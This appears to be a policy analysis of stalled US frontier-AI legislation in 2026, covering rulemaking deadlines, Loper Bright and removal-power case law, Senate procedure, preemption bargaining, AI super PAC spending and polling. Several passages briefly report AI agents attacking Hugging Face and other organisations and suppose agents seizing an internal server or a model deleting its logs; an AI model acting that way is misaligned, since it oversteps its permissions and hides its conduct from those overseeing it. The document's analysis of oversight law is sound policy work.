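Federal agencies can produce reports and guidance quickly, but binding rules require additional procedures and can take longer. Under Biden, agencies reported completing all the tasks that the president's AI order had set for its first 270 days, and many of those tasks involved reports and guidance. The Commerce Department took more than ten months to propose a rule requiring regular reports on large training runs, and had not finished it when Trump revoked the order.

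The usual rulemaking procedure is hard to complete in 180 days. White House reviewers can take up to 90 days to review a significant proposed rule and another 90 to review the final version. With 60 days for public comments in between, the process can take 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule. Reviewers can work faster, but a bill that sets a 180-day deadline should let the office issue temporary rules first and take comments afterwards.

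If five very large developers each sent four summaries of internal risks a year, and each developer's evaluator filed two reports, the office would receive 30 documents a year. If every evaluator's report led to a reply from the developer and an opinion on that reply, the total would be 50. The office could manage that number, but each document could concern a system that only a few dozen people outside the companies understand, and an incident report might arrive on the same day and require a decision within a week.

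Congress could reduce the new office's workload by moving CAISI's testers and agreements into it and by delaying some duties until it had hired a minimum number of technical staff. An administration that disliked the law could then avoid those duties by not hiring, but a fixed date for them to start regardless of staffing would limit that risk.

### Unclear statutes after *Loper Bright*

Even a well-staffed regulator would have less freedom to interpret its own statute than agencies once had. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) and told judges to find the best reading themselves. They may consider the agency's view but do not have to follow it.

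The case is unusually relevant to AI because it concerned outside monitors. Federal law allowed regulators to require observers on fishing boats but did not make clear whether herring boats had to pay for them. The regulators decided that they did, at a cost of up to about $710 a day. The Supreme Court sent the dispute back for lower courts to interpret the law without deferring to the regulators. A bill that put evaluators inside AI companies but did not specify who pays for them would be open to the same kind of lawsuit.

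The FRONTIER Act's failure to define loss of control is more dangerous. Suppose the office decided that the term covers agents that take over an internal server, and a developer disagreed. Under *Chevron*, a court would probably have accepted the office's reading if it was reasonable. Now a judge would choose between the two readings, perhaps years after the incident.

Congress can still give an agency discretion by saying so in the statute. Under *Loper Bright*, a statute may authorise an agency to define a particular term, and a court then checks mainly that the agency stayed within its authority and reasoned properly. The July bill could define loss of control to include any unauthorised access by a model to its developer's systems, and let the Under Secretary add cases by regulation. Judges also still defer more to agencies on facts than on questions of law, so they would be slower to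 second-guess a finding that a model deleted its logs than a ruling that deleting logs counts as loss of control.

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency could make decisions of great economic importance, so a statute needs to state the most far-reaching powers explicitly. The FRONTIER Act does this fairly well for emergency orders, since it expressly lets the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use. An agency that relied on a general duty of care to block models, or on Warner's vague phrase "high levels of performance", would be in a weaker position.

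### Officials the president can dismiss

A regulator that can stop a model worth billions of dollars needs some protection from political pressure. Congress used to provide this by forbidding the president to dismiss certain officials without a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court has removed much of that option. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), it ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in this way.

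In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court allowed Congress to limit the president's power to remove members of the FTC, which several commissioners run. Trump dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 without alleging misconduct. That September, the Court let the dismissal take effect while it considered whether to overrule the precedent. Anyone drafting an AI law should assume that the president can remove whoever leads the new regulator, whether that is one person or a commission.

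The July FRONTIER Act avoids a constitutional fight because it does not try to make anyone independent of the president. The president can fire the commerce secretary, who would appoint the Under Secretary. Officials who refused a president's request to suspend a critic's model or spare a donor's could lose their jobs. The private evaluators would be harder to dismiss but would depend on the Under Secretary for their licences.

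Even if Congress cannot forbid dismissals, it can make interference slower and more visible. The law could require the testing staff to send their findings to Congress and the secretary at the same time, and require the secretary to give written reasons whenever he or she overrules them. Ordinary civil-service rules could protect career testers from being fired for an unwelcome result, though that protection too depends on how far the courts extend the president's power. Senate confirmation of the Under Secretary would let senators ask about independence in public.

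Court review matters most, because the president cannot dismiss a federal judge. A hearing before a judge within ten days, instead of the July bill's wait of up to 45, would protect a company that officials had singled out. It would not stop officials from abusing their power in the opposite way, by leaving a dangerous model alone. To address that, Congress could let state attorneys general ask a court to make the office investigate a serious incident report, though judges are reluctant to tell agencies whom to pursue.

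## Why bills stall in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed at least half a dozen plans for frontier AI, and Congress had enacted none of them. A bill can fail at six stages: committee referral, markup, scheduling for floor time, the Senate's 60-vote threshold, agreement between the chambers on one text, and the president's signature. If a bill had an 80% chance of surviving each stage, its chance of becoming law would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The real odds are harder to calculate because the stages aren't independent. A dispute over state law that stops a bill in committee would probably stop it on the Senate floor too.

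Bills also lapse if they do not become law before the end of a two-year Congress, and their sponsors must then reintroduce them and start over in committee. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when the July FRONTIER Act, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill and nearly every other bill introduced in 2025 and 2026 will lapse. John Thune and Amy Klobuchar have already had to start over once. The AI bill they were negotiating in 2026 builds on one that they got through committee in the previous Congress, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

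### Committee referral

A new bill goes to the committee that has authority over its subject. The House often sends a broad bill to several committees, while the Senate usually picks one. Most bills get no further, because a committee's chair can ignore them.

Sponsors who choose an agency to oversee AI also choose which members of Congress will control the bill. The Senate Commerce Committee, which Ted Cruz chairs until January, oversees the Commerce Department. Hawley and Blumenthal would assign the testing to the Energy Department, which the energy committee oversees. Ted Lieu's "kill switch" bill gives power to the Department of Homeland Security, and one of Mark Warner's bills relies on the National Security Agency, so other committees have a claim to those bills. Lori Trahan argues that the public can see the work if it is done in the Commerce Department "rather than buried inside the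 national security apparatus". There is a good case for choosing the Commerce Department, but that choice leaves a bill dependent on the commerce committees.

A broad bill also attracts opposition. In June, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the Great American AI Act the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it. By September, Roll Call reported, its successor, the FRONTIER Act, had become unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats because it would override state law. Trahan's own party was divided over the bill before any committee voted on it.

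#### The select committee

Some Democrats want a new committee that would deal only with AI. Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan Senate committee in September (Keith 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Lieu privately pitched a House version to Democratic leaders, according to Solender.

On 19 November, while Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen were competing to lead the new Senate majority, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both of them about AI. The letter, published by his office (2026), asked for a "day-one plan for responsible regulation" and suggested a select committee with the power and resources to help the Senate keep up with the technology. The next day, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating how to establish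 guardrails quickly. Schumer won the contest on 1 December, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026).

Whether such a committee would speed up a law depends on its powers. Many select committees can investigate and hold hearings but cannot send a bill to the floor. Hickenlooper said in his letter only that the committee could "complement" the existing ones, not which kind it would be. The Commerce Committee would still decide what happened to AI bills unless the new committee could send them to the floor itself, and that would require existing chairs to give up some of their authority. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee in January and already has her own framework, would have reason to object. A select committee would also need staff who understand frontier models, and few people do. It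 would probably be most useful for investigating incidents, since it could concentrate on them for months and issue subpoenas if the Senate let it.

### Markup

At a markup, committee members propose changes to a bill and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. The chair decides whether to hold one.

Cruz had scheduled an AI markup before the August recess but cancelled it, saying he wanted to focus on child safety legislation (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). By then, OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face or was about to. In mid-September, he told reporters that the committee was working hard on a possible markup and that the question was whether the parties could agree.

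On 10 September, sources told Gold that the bill from Klobuchar, Cruz and Thune was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported a dispute over how far the bill should go. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said that any markup would have to wait for the lame duck, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress, and added, "I'm frustrated by that."

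A chair can hold a markup without the other party's agreement, since the majority has more seats on the committee. But Cruz would have gained little from a party-line vote in September, because the bill would then have needed Democratic votes to reach the 60-vote threshold on the Senate floor. That threshold can stop a bill long before a floor vote.

### Floor time

Leaders in both chambers decide which bills get a vote. None of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee in the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September. Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI companies "can self-police", and signalled that the House would not act before a recess lasting until after the election. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats asked him to delay the recess until lawmakers passed safeguards. Members can force a vote if 218 of them sign a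 petition, but Democrats were in the minority and would have needed Republicans to defy the Speaker.

Time is even scarcer in the Senate. To end debate on a contested bill, senators file a motion, wait two days and vote, and up to 30 more hours of debate can follow. Opponents can force them to do this twice, once to take up the bill and again before the final vote, so even a bill with 60 supporters can occupy the floor for a week or more. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said in September that he did not see an AI bill getting a vote, citing the tight schedule and other priorities.

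The Senate can also pass a bill quickly by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, if nobody objects. Warner tried this on 29 September with a pared-down bill that would create an AI safety board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Cruz blocked it by objecting. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and that federal standards must also deal with the "patchwork of state laws", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

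Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control. In *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026), he said a wider AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterms and probably in the lame-duck session too. Unanimous consent works best for bills without powerful opponents, which excludes most serious proposals to regulate frontier developers.

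### The votes in January 2027

The midterms considerably changed the party balance in Congress. By 4 December, Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats, with two races still uncalled (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). *Democrats to take control of the Senate in January* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) puts the new Senate at 56 to 44, though that figure is slightly less certain. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats before the election and had gained seven by the next morning, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided (Stanton and Bickerton, 2026, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*). They need both of those seats to reach 56. Hickenlooper's letter counts Mississippi as a win but says only that Democrats "could hold as many as 56 seats".

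The table assumes 56 Democratic senators, full attendance and no Democratic defections.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic votes | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 260 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate once debate ends | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

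If Democrats won both of the uncalled House races, they would need 28 House Republicans to override a veto. If they ended up with 55 senators, they would need five Republicans to end debate and 12 to override.

House Democrats could lose the votes of 42 of their members and still pass a bill. Michele Swers, a professor of American government at Georgetown University, told Lee that small groups within a party have a lot of influence when its majority is narrow, and will have less with a majority this large. In the Senate, a united Democratic party needs four Republicans to end debate, while the 53 Republicans in the current Senate need seven Democrats.

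The majority can avoid the Senate's 60-vote threshold by using a budget bill, as Republicans tried to do with the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. But the rules for those bills exclude provisions that have only an incidental effect on the budget, so a requirement that AI developers report incidents or admit evaluators would probably not qualify.

### One text for two chambers

Both chambers must pass a bill with identical text. One can accept the other's version, they can exchange amendments, or they can appoint members to negotiate a compromise, which each chamber must then approve.

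No frontier AI bill reached this stage in 2026, but House and Senate plans already differed on who should test models and whether the government should write binding standards. One party will control both chambers from January, which should make agreement easier but does not settle either question. Any change the House wants would also have to keep the support of the four Republican senators who agreed to end debate.

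### The president's signature

President Trump can sign a bill, veto it or do nothing. If he does nothing for ten days, not counting Sundays, the bill becomes law unless Congress has adjourned in the meantime, in which case the bill dies and Congress cannot override him. In the lame-duck session, this could happen to any bill that reaches Trump after 22 December 2026, even if the current Congress sits until its last day.

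In September, Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Asked why people should trust technology executives to regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." But the accord he signed with them the same day states that it may eventually make sense to put its steps into law. He has also reversed himself on AI before, as with his order on early access to models. So a veto is a real possibility, and probably his most likely response to a licensing bill, but it is not certain for every bill.

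The possibility of a veto matters even if the president never uses it. A Republican senator who votes to end debate on a bill that the president then vetoes has annoyed him without getting a law. So some of the four Republican votes may depend on what the White House says beforehand.

### The preemption bargain

Whether federal law should override state AI laws comes up at nearly every stage. AI companies and their allies want it to, so that developers have one set of rules. Many safety groups want federal minimum standards that states can exceed. Each side has allies in Congress who can stop a bill.

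In the new Senate, any 41 senators can block a bill by refusing to end debate, and there will be about 44 Republicans. If they follow Cruz in insisting that federal standards override state law, a bill that doesn't will fail. Democrats will control the House floor and can keep any bill that does override state law from coming to a vote. Cantwell, who opposes preemption by a weak federal standard, would have similar power over bills in her committee.

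If AI companies and safety groups can't get the federal law they each want, both would rather have none. A company that already complies with California's law would rather follow only that law than also face a federal floor, which would add federal duties without removing any state ones. A safety group would rather keep the state laws than have a weak federal law replace them. Each side can therefore block the other's preferred bill and accept that no federal law passes.

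A deal is still possible if the federal rules are strong enough. The company in the earlier example, with paperwork in fifty states, spends $10 million a year on state rules. If federal duties cost $6 million, it would pay $6 million under a full override, $10 million with no federal law, and up to $16 million under a floor. It would accept an override even if the federal duties cost $9 million. If states added audits that raised its costs to $40 million, it would accept federal duties costing almost that much. More state laws should make companies willing to accept stronger federal rules in exchange for an override.

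For the safety groups to benefit from a deal, the federal rules would have to be worth more than the state laws they gave up, including laws that states might pass later. That is hard to judge because nobody knows what California, for example, would pass in 2029, and an outdated federal law could go unchanged for years. Letting the override of state laws expire, as in the June draft, reduces the risk, but some Democrats disliked even a temporary override.

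The two versions of the FRONTIER Act suggest how hard it is to compromise on preemption. The version that overrides state rules had sponsors from both parties, but the version that sets a federal minimum, which states can exceed, lost Obernolte as a sponsor. According to Hashim and colleagues, he and Trahan are still talking. His absence is what one would expect if each side's demands drive the other away, though other changes in the bill may have put him off instead.

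#### What could loosen it

Congress could give companies some of what they want without overriding state laws. It could write an incident-reporting rule strict enough for California and New York to accept in place of their own, as their laws already allow. It could also offer money to states that accept federal audits. Companies would then have a minimum federal standard with much less duplication, though they would still have to worry about new state laws.

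Another way is to attach a deal to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades. An AI provision in that bill would not need its own week on the Senate floor, and a president could block it only by vetoing the whole bill. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a legal protection for internet companies, and Congress overrode him.

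Using the defence bill does more to secure floor time for AI provisions than to resolve disagreement over them. Its negotiators normally want the consent of the committees responsible for a subject before adding a provision on it, so Cruz or Cantwell could still object. An attempt in late 2025 to add an override of state AI laws failed, while narrower provisions, such as the Pentagon's framework for assessing AI models, have done better. A requirement for companies to report stolen model weights might be well suited to the defence bill, because it concerns national security and would displace little state law.

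### A bill that passed

Congress can pass laws about AI. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Online platforms must remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The act is a useful comparison with the frontier bill, on which its Senate sponsors, Cruz and Klobuchar, stalled.

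The Senate first approved the act by unanimous consent in December 2024, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended without a House vote. The sponsors reintroduced it in January 2025. The Senate passed it by unanimous consent in February, and the House passed it in April by 409 votes to 2.

The Take It Down Act had several advantages that frontier AI bills lack. The victims were easy to identify, and some were teenagers who told Congress about their experiences. Members did not have to decide how likely a catastrophe was. The Federal Trade Commission could enforce the rule requiring platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images, so Congress did not have to design a new regulator or fight over which department should house it. Large platforms, including Meta, supported the bill, and compliance would not delay their products. The first lady, Melania Trump, campaigned for it, and the president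 promised to sign it.

Most importantly, Congress did not have to bargain over preemption to pass the act. Nearly every state already had a law against sharing such images, and the federal act added to those laws without overriding them. Companies could accept the lack of preemption because the new duty was narrow and similar to what many of them already did.

Digital-rights groups warned that the act would lead platforms to remove lawful posts to avoid penalties, but they had no ally willing to object when a single objection would have stopped the bill. Warner's request in September, by contrast, drew an objection immediately.

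A narrow bill on incident reporting would have some of these advantages. AI agents have attacked identifiable victims, including Hugging Face, and reports need not delay a release. Proposals for government-set standards and a power to block models have almost none of these advantages, so they will be much harder to pass.

### After the incidents and the midterms

Some people in Washington think a law has become likely. Solender points out that the parties cooperate most often in crises. After the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Congress passed $1.2 trillion in infrastructure spending, a $280 billion bill on semiconductors and research, and the first major gun safety law in decades, all with votes from both parties. Hashim and colleagues see "substance and force" in the three bills of late 2026, and call it a remarkable shift that none would preempt stronger state laws.

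The midterms removed two obstacles, because Democrats will decide what reaches the House floor and who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. Winning four Republican votes in the Senate is also realistic. Hawley has called for mandatory testing before release, Kennedy has a kill switch bill, and Thune and Cruz have spent months on a bill about catastrophic risk. Democrats also have a reason to hurry, since Hickenlooper's letter describes the next two years as an audition before the presidential election.

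However, those four Republicans do not want the same law. Kennedy wants companies to control the switch, Cruz wants to deal with state laws, and Hawley wants to make developers liable. Of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues describe, only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer, and it has just one. The bills may lack preemption mainly because Democrats now write them without expecting Republican votes.

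Alarm alone was also not enough to pass a bill in September. AI agents had attacked real organisations, and current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten human survival. Members of both parties responded with letters, speeches and new bills, but Congress left for the election without passing any of the bills. Unlike the AI bills, the three laws in Solender's comparison also had a president who wanted to sign them.

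A law in 2027 is therefore more likely than it was in September, but the most likely law is narrower than the bills that safety groups prefer. A bill with the support of four Republican senators would need seven more senators and 30 House Republicans to override a veto. The White House task force's decision, due by about 12 February, should give Republican senators a better idea of what Trump would sign.

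## Lobbying, campaign money and public opinion

Members of Congress vote on AI with voters, donors and lobbyists in mind. By the autumn of 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and people in the AI industry were putting tens of millions of dollars into the midterms. One of the industry's two main campaign networks wanted Congress to override state AI laws, and the other wanted binding rules for frontier developers.

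### What each group wants

| Group | Asks for | Opposes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Federal testing of the strongest models, with the developer free to release them afterwards | Approval before release |
| Anthropic | Binding rules for frontier developers | Government power to block a model without first proving the danger in court |
| Venture investors such as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | One federal law in place of state laws | Regulation that they think protects established companies and helps China |
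| Chip and cloud companies | Faster permits for data centres, simpler export rules | Approval before release, differing state rules |
| Safety and consumer groups | Standards set by government, mandatory independent evaluation | A weak federal law that overrides stronger state ones |
| Teachers' unions | Less political influence for AI money | Candidates friendly to the industry |
| Free-market institutes | A federal statute that replaces state rules | 50 sets of rules |

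These groups disagree more about preemption than about testing. Groups from industry, civil society and labour all opposed the June House draft, the Washington Examiner reported, and preemption is probably part of the reason. The draft would have overridden state laws that safety groups wanted to keep. The override would have lasted three years, but the federal duties placed on companies in exchange would have lasted longer.

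Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including safety and consumer groups, wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September. They asked for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies signed the letter, but no trade union or AI company did. Daniel Kokotajlo and Malo Bourgon signed as individuals.

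The July FRONTIER Act meets only one of these three demands, the one for outside evaluation. The November revision would also meet the demand on state law, so it differs from what these groups want mainly in who sets the standard.

### Where the money comes from

Companies report their federal lobbying every three months. The reports give total spending and often list bills, but companies don't have to disclose what they asked for. A filing that mentions the FRONTIER Act therefore doesn't show whether the company wanted a stronger or weaker bill. Election spending is easier to interpret because the public can see which candidate it was meant to help.

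Most of that spending goes through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors, but a nonprofit that gives to one can often keep its own donors secret.

Leading the Future is the main industry network. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found that the network's Democratic arm ran an ad praising a Utah candidate who "fought back against MAGA", while another AI super PAC ad called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". The donors evidently cared more about a candidate's position on AI than about party.

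Anthropic is the largest known funder on the other side. By November it had given $40 million to the nonprofit arm of Public First, twice the gift reported earlier in Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. The Public First campaign network depends heavily on Anthropic, though its leader, Brad Carson, is one of the most prominent opponents of letting AI companies write their own rules. Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation.

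| Network | Main donors | Record in the November election |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Lost three competitive races, won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic and some of its staff | Its Democrats won, most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

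By 6 November, AI super PACs had spent $72.3 million on candidates, and the groups that favour more regulation had outspent the industry side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total at over $180 million, but it counts donations, including money that the groups had not spent on candidates. It also adds Anthropic's donations to those of Andreessen and Brockman, although the two sides funded opposing campaigns. The total is a fair measure of how much a few rich donors care about AI policy, but not of how much money opposed regulation.

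### Alex Bores in New York

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wrote the RAISE Act. He and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, announced campaigns for the US House in the same week of October 2025, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

The two main networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. Bores lost to Micah Lasher in June. The spending figures come from Sledge's analysis of federal records for The Intercept, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), which Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises.

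Bores might have lost even without the industry's spending, and the $21.3 million includes money spent on both sides, so his loss does not show that industry money beat him. The industry had at least as much reason to oppose Wiener, who had also written California's stricter SB 1047, but he won his seat in November with Public First's support.

Leading the Future may have cared less about the seat than about warning other legislators. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry groups' aims as blocking state AI rules and punishing lawmakers who push them. A state senator who saw what happened to Bores might quietly drop an AI bill, and election results would not show it. Illinois still enacted its law in July, though legislators there had probably done most of the work on it before the New York primary.

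Bores, who may have been looking for consolation after losing, told The Intercept that the spending had made AI a bigger political issue. Leading the Future did become more cautious, and by 26 October it had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million left. Bot Mutiny also reports that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog says this broke disclosure rules.

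### What the midterms showed

Leading the Future's largest bet in the general election was on Darline Graham, a Republican who lost the Senate race in South Carolina. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First had an interest in that interpretation, and its own results don't support it very well. All four of its Democrats that Gage lists won, but four of its five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, it backed the Republican Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future supported.

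A candidate's party predicts the results much better than AI money does. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together advertise 11 defeats in 11 attempts, but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so they beat ten candidates. Nine of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing toward Democrats.

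Success rates are also easy to inflate. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. An AI group could get a similar record by donating to candidates who would have won anyway, though the donations might still earn goodwill from some of them.

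#### Did AI decide votes?

The morning after the election, Hashim concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI had not decided people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) calls AI "a newly prominent issue" among many. Candidates from both parties campaigned on lost jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots.

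Other accounts give AI more of the credit for the Democratic victories. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that anger over data centres helped fuel them, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes them partly to anxiety about AI. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against technology companies or data centres. The ads show that campaigns thought the subject would help them, which is decent evidence that it did, though campaigns can misjudge what moves voters.

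The clearest votes on AI were local ones on data centres, which voters opposed in 40 of 41 ballot measures. However, opposing a data centre because of noise or electricity prices does not imply wanting Congress to put evaluators inside OpenAI. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Lori Trahan argues that voters backed AI guardrails (Trahan, 2026). This goes further than the results justify, because the party they elected promised many other things as well as guardrails.

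The election still matters a lot for AI policy. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear industry super PACs less, and predicts that a bill stronger than the July FRONTIER Act will pass in the first few months of 2027. That seems optimistic, because President Trump can veto it and Democrats may not agree. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that many different types of Democrat won, with little consensus among them.

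Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature, and WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings and subpoenas to examine how federal agencies are handling AI. It also expects closer scrutiny of how developers test and monitor their models, and thinks lawmakers may look into companies' financial ties to the administration, such as donations for the White House ballroom. It advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress. A company that exaggerates its safety work could face embarrassing questions from January, even if Congress passes no law.

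### What the polls measure

An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten called it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports similar support for protecting workers. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, the usual argument against slowing down.

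*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that another poll, in September, had found that half of voters thought AI was moving too fast. Two random samples of 1,000 people each would rarely differ by more than about four percentage points by chance, so the 14-point gap between the polls probably has another cause. One poll covered all adults and the other covered voters, and small differences in wording can also affect people's answers.

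Neither finding measures how much people would give up for safety. Keeping AI under human control sounds as if it has no drawbacks. People might answer differently if the question mentioned a three-month delay in a new medical tool or explained that a private evaluator would do the checking. The polls are good evidence that the public is worried, but they don't show support for any particular bill.

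Poll results also differ on how much AI matters to voters, mostly because the questions differ. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects the first two results in the table, and Gage reports the third.

| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | The most important issue in deciding a vote, in the voter's own words | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
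| Reuters/Ipsos | "The most important problem facing the US today" | 3% picked AI |
| NBC exit poll | Whether AI and data centres were a factor in a vote | 56% called them a crucial or major factor |

A voter can have several major concerns but only one most important one, and may say data centres matter when a pollster asks, even if they would never have brought them up. The NBC figure probably overstates how much AI changed votes, and the Times figure probably understates it, since it misses people who care about AI because of their job or their electricity bill.

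### Why popular rules can fail

Voters rank AI low among their concerns, which weakens supporters of AI legislation in Congress. A representative who votes against an AI bill may slightly annoy most constituents, but few of them will choose a candidate for that reason. In a House race with 300,000 voters, 0.5% is 1,500 people and 3% is 9,000. Either group could decide a close race if AI changed all its members' votes, but many would have voted for the same party anyway.

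Carson argues that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", and Hashim and colleagues compare AI to gun safety and abortion, which have swung elections without being most people's main concern. The comparison is reasonable, but the gun safety and abortion movements spent decades building organisations that tell members how each politician voted, and AI groups have only recently started building theirs.

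Companies have a further advantage, which the economist Mancur Olson described in 1965. A few firms that each face a large cost have much more reason to organise than millions of people who each stand to gain a little. In the earlier example of two developers racing to release a model, a rule that made both wait spared everyone else an expected loss of $1.8 billion. That is about $5 for each American, which would prompt hardly anyone to call a senator. Each developer would have to postpone $60 million in sales. If its managers thought an accident was very unlikely, they would have reason to spend millions fighting the rule.

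The largest firms can also easily afford campaign spending. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First was about a quarter of 1% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, which Hashim and colleagues put at $16.3 billion. A consumer group would struggle to raise the same amount from small donors. In 2026, much of the money on the safety side came from an AI company, which helps advocates of regulation but makes them dependent on a company they want to regulate.

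Incidents can overcome some of these disadvantages, because an actual victim attracts more attention than an expected loss. The attack on Hugging Face led to Senate hearings within weeks. But public attention fades, and companies' lobbyists are still working when committees settle the definitions.

### How companies changed their position

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that the United States should consider an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away and ensure compliance with safety standards". The following year, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 and argued that rules for frontier AI should come from the federal government.

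In May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". Asked whether NIST should set standards, he replied, "I don’t think we need it. It can be helpful." He wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, also opposed requiring approval before release.

Altman's explanation was that experience had left him "more afraid that it could go too far". He may have meant it, but the political incentives had also changed since President Biden left office. Ted Cruz, who chaired the hearing, wanted to avoid European-style regulation. Altman also needed permits and export approvals from the new administration, so he had good reasons to stop asking for a licensing agency.

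In its June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI partly returned to its earlier position and accepted mandatory federal testing. It also endorsed the model shared by the three state laws, although its president, Greg Brockman, was a major donor to a network that wants Congress to override them. Brockman's donations are personal, but legislators may reasonably wonder which position to take seriously. After the summer's incidents, Ortutay and Sanders report, leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up.

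### Concern or self-interest

Companies that ask for regulation may be worried about what they are building, or they may want rules that suit them, and the request alone is not enough to tell which. Even a warning that a model could be catastrophic can help promote it, because the warning implies that the model is powerful.

A company's stated concern is more credible when it acts against its own commercial interests. Anthropic delayed its next model while its rivals remained free to continue, and it funded candidates who want binding rules on companies like itself. Both actions are hard to explain if the company's concern is purely for show. They do not prove selflessness, since a reputation for caution can attract customers and staff.

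The details of the companies' proposals suggest self-interest. There are principled arguments for OpenAI's clause on missed testing deadlines and Anthropic's clause on court approval, but each clause also protects the company that proposed it from costly delays. Rules that resemble a company's existing practices also benefit that company, because its rivals would have to spend more to comply.

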